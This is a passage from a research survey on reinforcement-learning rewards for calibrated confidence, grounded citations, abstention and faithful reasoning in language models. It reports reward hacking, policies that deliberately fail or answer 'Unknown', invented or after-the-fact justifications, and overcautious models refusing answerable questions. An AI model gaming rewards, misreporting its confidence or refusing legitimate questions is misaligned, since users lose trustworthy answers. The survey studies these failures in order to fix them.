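Tan, Lin and colleagues' theorem implies a simple check for this flaw, which is to compare the rewards for a right answer and a wrong answer, both stated with confidence close to 0. If the wrong one earns more, a policy can increase its reward by making mistakes. Under RLCR, both earn about 0. Under the log score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for being right can offset it. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule, but boundedness alone isn't enough.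 If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier term, a right answer stated with zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 while a wrong one earns 0, and a policy gets more reward by failing deliberately whenever p is below one half.

### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two passages. A third of the prompts contained both needed passages, a third contained one and a third contained neither. Every prompt also included distracting passages. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only right answers, either alone or with a second large model trained to predict whether each answer is right. The other tests cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

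| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUC | Six other tests: right | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for right answers has the scores we would expect if it stated 100% confidence almost every time. Its calibration error equals its error rate, and its AUC is at chance. With RLCR, accuracy on HotpotQA was less than a point lower, and the model's stated confidence became somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC of 0.69 is still modest, though, and its average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers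 to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in the competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR also prompts the policy to discuss its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, but the reward seems to matter more than the discussion. Adding the discussion to the model trained only for right answers lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

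In a second experiment, the policy trained on mathematics. RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects, it cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. A version first trained to imitate a stronger model's discussions of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

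### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy. Training for accuracy shifts probability towards correct answers, and the policy tends to be more confident in those, so its average confidence rises. If the policy is already overconfident, training for calibration has to lower that average, and they prove that the two updates then conflict.

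The short form of their proof assumes the success rate stays fixed while training reduces the calibration error. In practice, a policy that gets more answers right becomes less overconfident even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Their result also concerns individual training steps, so it is compatible with the proof that the best policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated.

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) splits each response into the reasoning with its answer and the confidence that follows. Each part has its own reward and GRPO advantage, which changes the probabilities of only that part's tokens. The policy therefore gains nothing by giving a wrong answer to make its confidence look accurate.

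The target confidence is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. With equal weights and six right answers out of ten, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and the target. Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. In this example, a policy that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 0.8, although only 60% of its answers are right.

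Even so, DCPO did well in practice. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, which had to state its confidence with each answer.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues stress the results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where RLCR got 32.8% right and ordinary GRPO 40.0%. But that test has only 30 problems, and the average gap in the table is less than one point. On three programming tests, RLCR's accuracy was about three points lower than GRPO's on average. The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is mixed. DCPO beat RLCR on average in both mathematics and programming. When the researchers kept the rest of DCPO but gave both parts a shared signal, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error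 doubled to 0.258. They tested only this model, and none of the tasks involved answering from documents.

### Policies that learned to fail

Damani and colleagues tested rewards that could encourage deliberate failure but found no clear cases of it. Tan, Lin and colleagues did find clear cases when they trained several small models with different rewards. They left out the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. For this version of HotpotQA, the researchers removed two passages at random, which made questions harder when the answer depended on a missing passage. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems.

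| Reward | Does deliberate failure ever pay? | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers + 2 × Brier | Yes, below p = 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answers + log score | Yes, below p ≈ 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
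| RLCR | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

The log reward did the most damage on hard questions. On ordinary HotpotQA, with no passages removed, accuracy was 64.7%, one point below training that rewarded only correct answers, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the problem.

Passing the theoretical check didn't guarantee good results, either. One reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is now the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence loses 1.40, compared with 0.81 under RLCR. A model never gains under this reward by answering wrong on purpose, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, 20 percentage points lower than when training rewarded only correctness. Rewards that punish overconfidence more harshly generally produced less overconfident models, so a developer can choose whether the remaining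 errors in confidence tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

Towards the end of training, some of the failing policies replied "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. This is close to what a faithful model should do when the passages it needs are missing, but it is a failure here because the policies also gave up on questions they could have answered. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with almost none. For answers from documents, saying so with full confidence is more natural, because the plain report on the drug trial is a claim about the source.

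### Declining when the documents don't answer

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, which trains a model in two stages to answer or refuse questions. The first stage uses 300 questions that can be answered from the supplied documents. Each statement that contains an expected answer earns 0.5, then gains another 0.5 if its citation supports it or loses 0.5 if not. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. It adds a reward of 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one.

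These amounts imply a threshold, as λ did. Let a be the probability that the documents answer the question. A policy gets 1.5 for answering an answerable question with one correct, well-cited statement and about 1 for refusing an unanswerable one. Attempting an answer therefore has the higher expected reward when 1.5a > 1 − a, or a > 0.4. With three such statements, the threshold drops to about 0.22, so the reward favors attempting questions that call for long lists at lower values of a.

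Software counts a response as a refusal only if its similarity to a standard apology is above 0.85. A response that declines in plain words, without the apology, would probably earn no reward.

Sim and colleagues measure refusals with the average of two F1 scores, one for answering answerable questions and one for refusing unanswerable ones. The table shows this score, out of 100, on ExpertQA, which they didn't use for training. All three models reason before they answer.

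| Model | Before | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages | Questions attempted, before → after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 | 31.5 | 41.7 | 52.9 | 82% → 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 25.9 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 83% → 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 98% → 45% |

The first stage made the models attempt more questions, but it helped when the second stage followed. Perhaps a policy that has learned to find answers is better at noticing when there aren't any. The trained models still attempted too many questions. A model that attempted every question scored 23.9, which implies that only about 31% of them were answerable.

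Results were uneven among models that answered without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B attempted 1% to 4% of questions before training and all of them afterwards, even on ELI5, where the documents could answer only 21%. Qwen3-4B also attempted nearly all questions. Qwen3-8B learned to refuse, attempting 34% of the ELI5 questions. GRPO may partly explain this, because when all eight sampled responses to an unanswerable question attempt an answer, there is no refusal to reward.

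The deduction for bad citations was essential for Qwen3-8B. Without it, the model tried to answer almost every question, and its refusal score on QAMPARI, a set of questions with lists as answers, fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the same score as a model that never refuses.

Some models also refused too often. After tuning on Trust-Align, a collection of examples and preference pairs made with GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B attempted only 4.6% of the ELI5 questions. In another case, a model concluded in its reasoning that Josef Bican had scored the most goals of any footballer, with 805, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer.

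### Warning the user and answering anyway

*GRACE* lets the model answer from memory as long as it warns the user. The model either quotes evidence and answers from it, or says that the documents are insufficient and then offers a best guess. For the drug question, a response of the second kind might say that the report doesn't cover strokes, then add, as outside knowledge, that high blood pressure raises the risk.

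The researchers collected passages with several search methods and then balanced the questions. For half, they made sure that the supporting passages were present. For the other half, they replaced them with distracting ones, so the policy couldn't recognize an unanswerable question just by its irrelevant passages. The reward has stages:

- a response in the wrong format gets 0, and one in the right format gets 0.5;
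- correctly choosing between evidence and a warning adds 1, and a wrong choice ends the scoring;
- if the model correctly chose evidence, it gets more for the overlap of its quotation and answer with the reference versions.

The guess after a warning earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage answers from memory. It doesn't discourage bad guesses either.

The next table shows the share of responses that a judge model accepted. For unanswerable questions, the response had to warn or decline, and a correct guess without a warning counted as wrong. QASPER contains questions about research papers. ARENA is another reinforcement learning method, whose reward does not account for missing evidence.

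| Model | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
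| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

Trust-Align scored 96.6% on unanswerable questions because it refused nearly everything, as its low score on answerable questions (the column to the left) shows. The untrained Llama also refused too often on HotpotQA, though less severely, and GRACE overcorrected this. The trained model answered the answerable questions but gave no warning on more than half of the unanswerable ones. On QASPER, both GRACE models improved greatly on unanswerable questions. Qwen lost 4.6 points on the answerable ones, while Llama lost little or nothing.

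These results come from single training runs on small models. The test also counts a question as unanswerable when the search missed the annotated evidence, though another passage might sometimes have contained the answer. Training needs annotated evidence too, which many document collections lack. When the final stage rewarded only exact matches with the reference evidence and answer, the model got slightly more HotpotQA answers right, but the overlap between its quotations and the annotated evidence fell from 70.4% to 21.8%. Few quotations match exactly, so the policy got little credit for choosing nearly the right words.

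### Confidence in the grade

RLCR trains a policy to state how likely its answer is to be graded correct. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string matching, so the policy learned to predict whether its wording would match the reference. In the tests of *GRACE*, Qwen3-4B matched the reference exactly on 65.2% of answerable HotpotQA questions, while the judge accepted 91.6%. A policy perfectly calibrated to exact matching would therefore look badly underconfident to a person reading its answers.

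A checker usually errs in the other direction. Take the checker from an earlier example, which accepts 90% of supported sentences and 30% of unsupported ones. If a claim has probability p of being supported, the checker accepts it with probability

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

and this is the confidence that earns the most. A claim with a 10% chance of being supported gets a stated confidence of 36%. The abstention threshold moves as well. With λ = 1, answering pays once p exceeds one third instead of one half. If the checker always accepts a particular unsupported claim, perhaps because it sounds like common medical knowledge, the policy should learn to state that claim with nearly 100% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues warn of this kind of leakage from grading errors into confidence.

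Even a perfect checker only lets a model learn how likely it is that the source supports an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. Given the journalist's mistaken story, a well-calibrated model could answer "The trial found that the drug reduced strokes" and state 99% confidence. That figure would be accurate as the chance that the newspaper story supports the answer, but not as the chance that the trial found this. A user who saw only "99% confident" couldn't tell which was meant.

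### A doubtful number beside a firm sentence

RLCR reads the policy's confidence from a separate field after the answer. A policy that writes "Yes. The drug prevents strokes." and puts 0.3 in the field earns the same reward as if it had hedged the sentence. In DCPO, the confidence reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence number, so any effect on the wording would be a side effect. Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Tan, Lin and colleagues judged confidence by the numbers, so their results don't show that the prose became suitably hedged.

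That gap matters because people act on the wording of an answer. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that readers relied on plain statements just as often as on openly certain ones. If an app hides the confidence score, or a user copies only the sentence into an email, the reader never sees the doubt. Readers also can't tell from a single score which part of a long answer is doubtful. Tan, Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence, which helps readers find the doubtful parts but doesn't change the wording.

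Training can reward the wording of an answer directly. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, a 2024 method whose reward depends on how confident a listener takes the speaker to be. According to Tan, Lin and colleagues, LACIE encouraged models to abstain when they were unsure.

Replacing q in RLCR's formula with the listener's estimate shows how such a reward could treat the drug answers. Suppose the claim that the drug prevents strokes has a 20% chance of being marked right, and the plain report has a 98% chance.

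| Answer | Chance of being marked right | Confidence the listener infers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yes | 20% | 95% | −0.52 |
| Hedged yes | 20% | 60% | −0.12 |
| Plain report | 98% | 95% | 0.96 |

The hedge reduces the loss on the doubtful claim, and the plain report keeps nearly the full reward despite its firm wording. But the listener would have to infer confidence much as human readers do. Otherwise, the policy could learn stock phrases that lower the listener's confidence estimate but that people skip over.

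## Do rewards for right answers keep the reasoning tied to the evidence?

The rewards described so far mostly score the answer or the confidence stated with it. Many newer systems also choose what to search for and write out their reasoning between searches, but developers often reward them only for a correct final answer. A policy can earn that reward by searching, ignoring the results and answering from memory. The reward also doesn't discourage it from inventing a link between the documents and the answer.

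*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives an example of how this could mislead a doctor. A system finds a guideline and recommends the right heart drug. It justifies the choice with a figure from memory, a 38% drop in cardiovascular events, when the trial found 14%. The recommendation would earn the full reward, but a doctor who believed the 38% figure might monitor the patient less closely.

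### From search to answer

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check three links in the text that such a system produces:

- Reasoning to search: does the query look for something that the preceding reasoning showed to be missing?
- Information to reasoning: is the reasoning after a search a valid summary of the results, or a valid deduction from them?
- Reasoning to answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

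Suppose a model working on the drug question notes that it needs the trial's stroke results, searches for them and finds the report. If it then writes "The report confirms fewer strokes" and answers "Yes", it fails only the second link.

The table shows how four open systems with 7 billion parameters did on HotpotQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links. For the third, software checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning.

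| System | Right answers | Reasoning to search | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The systems got similar numbers of questions right but differed greatly on the links. A system could score low without misreporting its evidence. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often went from one search to the next without discussing the results, and it tended to continue until it reached the search limit and had to answer. As a result, much of the reasoning the judge was checking for was missing.

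Zhou, Feng and colleagues then trained a model like Search-R1 but with extra rewards. A right answer earned 1, good use of retrieved information up to 0.05, and an answer that appeared in the reasoning up to 0.02. They didn't reward the first link because, they say, all the systems already did well on it, though DeSA did not. The extra rewards started only after the first pass through the training data, except in the last row of the table. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions.

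| Reward | Right answers | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Plus information to reasoning | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Plus reasoning to answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| Plus information to reasoning, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | Not reported |

The extra rewards didn't reduce accuracy, and may have raised it slightly. The gain in the use of information is harder to interpret, because the reward model that scored this use during training also produced the scores in the table. The gain was 17 points on Natural Questions but half a point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts.

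Zhou, Feng and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to reward hacking, because the faithfulness score rose further while the gain in accuracy nearly disappeared. They may be right, but a policy that used its documents more carefully without answering more accurately would produce the same numbers. Only a judge that was not used in training could distinguish between these explanations.

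### Before and after training

Scores taken after training can't alone show whether rewarding only right answers made a system less faithful. A 2026 benchmark called *GRACE* (unrelated to the method for warning users in the last section) compares scores from before and after training. It counts a reasoning step as faithful if the source supports every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction.

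Human annotators labeled 2,044 steps from 437 pieces of reasoning by ten models. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers picked cases where model judges disagreed, so the figure for ordinary cases could be quite different.

They also trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO. One version received a reward only for its answers. The other also received a process reward, in which a model trained on labeled reasoning scored individual steps. The answer score below is F1 on questions about Wikipedia passages. The last two columns give the average faithfulness of the steps, as rated by two judge models.

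| Model | Reward | Answer score | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None (untrained) | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answers | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answers and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None (untrained) | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and steps | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None (untrained) | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
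| 8B | Answers | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answers and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answer score more than doubled while its faithfulness fell by about four points. Faithfulness also fell slightly in the 8B model but rose slightly in the 4B model, so the decline isn't inevitable. The process reward raised faithfulness above its starting level at every size, though only by one or two points in the larger models.

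Differences that small are uncertain. The Qwen judge also helped label the data used for the process reward, as did another Gemma 4 model. The score is an average over steps, so a policy could raise it by adding safe, empty steps, much as Pham and colleagues' policies did with their answers.

### Two methods called FaithRL

In February 2026, two research groups independently published methods called FaithRL, both of which give credit to individual steps.

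*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. One of them, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles. But only 6% of its reasoning traces had no unfaithful sentences, or 39% when only the sentences most relevant to the answer were counted.

To find out whether such errors matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false statements. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. This figure is close to a worst case, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each example and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors.

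During training, a checker checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first unfaithful sentence, software cuts the text, and the policy writes a new continuation from the last faithful sentence. The original and new attempts share the same beginning. If the original gets −1 and the new one gets +1, the shared beginning gets 0 on average, so training mostly affects the part where they differ.

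The method also rewards sentences directly. If the final answer is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. A policy could pad its reasoning with safe repetitions, so a faithful sentence that closely resembles an earlier one loses 0.2, and further repetitions lose more.

In the small DeepSeek model, the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning behind right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-32B judged this test and was not the checker used in training. The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

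| Training of the small DeepSeek model | Faithful answers | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the second attempts | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Ordinary GRPO made this model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. The model's answer score fell even though the reward was for right answers, so ordinary GRPO may be a weak baseline. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO lowered the share of faithful answers from 90.1% to 81.8%. Nie and colleagues didn't report a run without the sentence rewards, so it is hard to tell how much those rewards contributed.

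*Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithRL, which uses a stricter test. A step counts as faithful only if it relies on evidence that the dataset marks as necessary for the answer. A correct statement drawn from a distracting passage would pass Nie and colleagues' checker but fail this test.

Training makes only the faithful steps more likely when an attempt has a positive advantage, and only the unfaithful steps less likely when the advantage is negative. Faithful steps in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer are therefore not penalized, whereas Nie and colleagues' method would penalize them.

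Gui and colleagues also set the rewards for answers according to the starting model's record. If it gets a share x of questions right and a share y wrong, then a right answer or a justified refusal earns y, a needless refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses x. On a question that the documents can answer, attempting an answer pays only when the chance of being right is above

x / (x + y).

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong, so its threshold would be 62%. Qwen2.5-7B started with fewer wrong answers (59.2% right and 16.3% wrong), so its threshold would be higher, at 78%.

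During training, the share of faithful steps in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It hardly changed with ordinary GRPO, so this is another case where rewarding only answers didn't noticeably reduce faithfulness. The next table shows what each part of the method contributed, averaged over three sets of questions. The remaining responses were needless refusals.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong |
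|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new answer rewards | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with credit for steps | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Each part alone reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the number of right ones. Together they halved the wrong answers with almost no loss of right ones, but the method needs datasets with annotated evidence.

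### Withholding the reward for a right answer

In Nie and colleagues' method, a right answer keeps its own reward even when all the reasoning behind it is unfaithful. Chen, Zhang and Cai withhold that reward. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, followed by an answer. A checker estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score f is their average. If any claim falls short or has no citation, f is −0.5. The reward is

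The reward is (1 if the answer is right and f is above 0, otherwise 0) + 0.5f + 0.2 × share of relevant searches − 0.1 × share of the search budget used.

The condition on f in the first term is the gate. The table omits the two search terms and uses an assumed f of 0.9 when the citations support every claim.

| Answer | Every claim supported? | Reward | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
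| Right | Yes | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Right | No | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | No | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without the gate, a right answer with an invented justification receives a higher reward than a wrong answer with a sound one, but with the gate it receives a lower reward.

Chen, Zhang and Cai measured accuracy on four medical exams and benchmarks, and evaluated citations on 800 of the questions. Unsupported claims include those with no citation. The last column compares the model's claims with the evidence physicians would expect to see.

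| Training | Right answers | Unsupported claims | Match with physicians' evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Without the gate or f | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Without the reward for relevant searches | 73.4% | 6.5% | 79.8 |
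| Without the cost of searching | 74.9% | 5.8% | 81.5 |

This is the clearest case of harm from answer-only training. Accuracy rose by five points, but the rate of unsupported claims nearly doubled. Medical exam questions may make it especially easy for a model to answer without using the evidence, since it can often answer them from memory. The overall quality rating alone would have hidden the problem, because it rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 even though its component for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

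Adding f to the reward cut unsupported claims from 28.5% to 12.8%, and the gate cut them further to 4.7%. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training reward, judged the claims. An all-or-nothing rule could encourage very short summaries, but the better match with the physicians' evidence suggests that the policy didn't simply leave things out.

### When the reasoning only has to match the answer

A reward that compares the model's reasoning only with the model's answer is easier to exploit. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about images. They call reasoning faithful if its conclusion matches the final answer. This definition resembles the last of Zhou, Feng and colleagues' three links and doesn't involve checking the reasoning against the image.

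Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate, but their reasoning and answers increasingly failed to match. Rewarding them for matching corrected this. Training on examples with misleading text made the models more robust to false captions, but combining it with the matching reward made training unstable and risked collapse into shortcuts, with little gain in robustness.

A model can earn a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its answer without using the image. It can copy a caption into its reasoning and give the answer that follows from it, and the two will agree whether the caption is true or false. Only the separate reward for right answers discourages this, and only when the caption is false. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding agreement alone than against rewards that check each step against a source.

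### Support without influence

A checker can establish that a cited passage supports a claim, but not that the model made the claim because of that passage. Menick and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for GopherCite's quotations. A citation added after the fact can be accurate, and the checker will judge it the same way as one the model relied on. Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that their reward enforces only that the cited text supports the claim.

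To test whether documents influence a model's answers, researchers have to change what the model receives. Chen, Zhang and Cai replaced the search results with irrelevant text. Accuracy dropped by 17 points in the model trained with the full reward and by 5 points in the one trained only for right answers, so the first relied more on its documents. But if the 17-point drop is measured from its average of 75.1%, it still got about 58% right without useful evidence, partly no doubt by guessing on multiple-choice questions. The documents were therefore probably unnecessary for many of its right answers, however well the citations matched. The test also can't identify which of several cited passages affected an answer.

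Zhao and colleagues replaced the models' written reasoning with an empty remark. Across five models and five sets of questions about images, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points. The models could often reach the right answer without their usual reasoning, so that reasoning may not be how they reach it.

A failed check can reveal something about the model's computation, depending on which link fails. If the reasoning concludes "no" and the answer is "yes", the reasoning can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer. A conflict between the reasoning and the source is less informative because, as *GRACE* points out, a step can reflect the model's actual reasoning and still contradict the source. For instance, a model might misread 4 mmHg as 14 and work from the wrong number.

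## How can faithfulness be measured separately from how convincing an answer is?

If readers approve of more of a model's answers after training, the answers may be better supported by their sources, or they may only sound better. An overall rating doesn't show which. Evaluators can score support and appeal separately, or keep one fixed and change the other.

### Separate scores for usefulness and citations

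*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports a human audit of four search engines that answered questions in prose with links to web pages. Each engine received 1,450 questions, ranging from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Before judging the citations, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency and on whether it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". The helpfulness rating, which the paper calls perceived utility, is therefore close to a reader's impression before checking anything.

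Two scores describe the citations:

- citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support;
- citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

For both, annotators used Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test. Suppose an answer to the drug question makes three statements. It cites the trial report for the 4 mmHg fall in blood pressure, cites the report again for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, and cites nothing for the claim that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. Recall is 33%, because only the first statement is fully supported. Precision is 50%, because only one of the two citations supports its statement. Citing a medical textbook for the last statement would raise both scores to 67%. Citing every page on the internet for every statement would give high recall but very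 low precision.

| Engine | Fluency | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat had the highest ratings for fluency and utility, although its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. Across the engines, citation precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96. That figure rests on four averages, and the utility ratings span less than 0.3 points. It also compares engines rather than individual answers, so within any single engine, the answers that seemed more helpful could still have had better citations.

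Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was irrelevant to the question. Pham and colleagues' policies learned to do something similar because it raised their reward.

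Checking an answer with citations took about four minutes and cost a dollar. Annotators judged whole sentences, so a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim counted as unsupported. Liu and colleagues point out that the scores also don't measure truth.

These engines date from early 2023. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models on questions that require a web search, giving every model the same search tool. The models answered between 60.0% and 83.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy alone can be misleading. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-4.1 both got about 65% right, but Claude declined to answer 26.9% of the questions and GPT-4.1 only 3.7%, so GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer to almost a third of all the questions and Claude to about 8%. The test compares final answers with known ones and doesn't check citations, so it doesn't update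 Liu and colleagues' figures.

### The same claims in different words

Separate scores can reveal that a well-liked engine cites badly, but not how much of its appeal comes from its wording. To find out, evaluators can write each answer in an assertive and a hedged version, do this for both supported and unsupported answers, and show each reader only one version. Suppose readers approve of the answers at these invented rates:

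| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 90% | 70% |
| Unsupported | 60% | 30% |

The effect of support is the average gain from having it, with the wording held fixed:

((90 − 60) + (70 − 30)) / 2 = 35 points.

The effect of style is the average gain from firm wording, with support held fixed:

((90 − 70) + (60 − 30)) / 2 = 25 points.

These readers do care about support, but firm wording adds 30 points to an unsupported answer and only 20 to a supported one.

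We can use the same rates to calculate how a change in style would affect overall approval. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are supported, and half of both the supported and unsupported answers are assertive. Readers would approve of 66% of all answers. If training makes 90% of both groups assertive without changing which answers are supported, approval rises to about 76%. A developer who saw only that ten-point rise might think the model had become more reliable.

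The rewording must not change the claims, so it should avoid hedges such as "might", which weaken the claim itself. A better hedge expresses the speaker's uncertainty, as in "I'm not certain, but I believe the drug prevents strokes." Other annotators should confirm that both versions make the same claims, and the versions should be about equally long. Rewriting finished answers is also better than telling a model to sound cautious, because that instruction changed how often the models refused in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

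With 100 independent ratings in each cell of the table, the margin of error is about 8.5 points for either effect. Showing that style matters more for unsupported answers than for supported ones would take nearly 300 ratings per cell. If the same people rate many answers, their ratings aren't independent, and the test requires more ratings.

This design measures a bias in the readers, or in a reward model if one does the rating. It doesn't measure how often the policy writes unsupported answers. It also tests only the kind of wording that the evaluators vary. A reader who ignores confident wording could still be misled by an invented quotation or a carefully chosen fragment of the source.

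### The same question with different evidence

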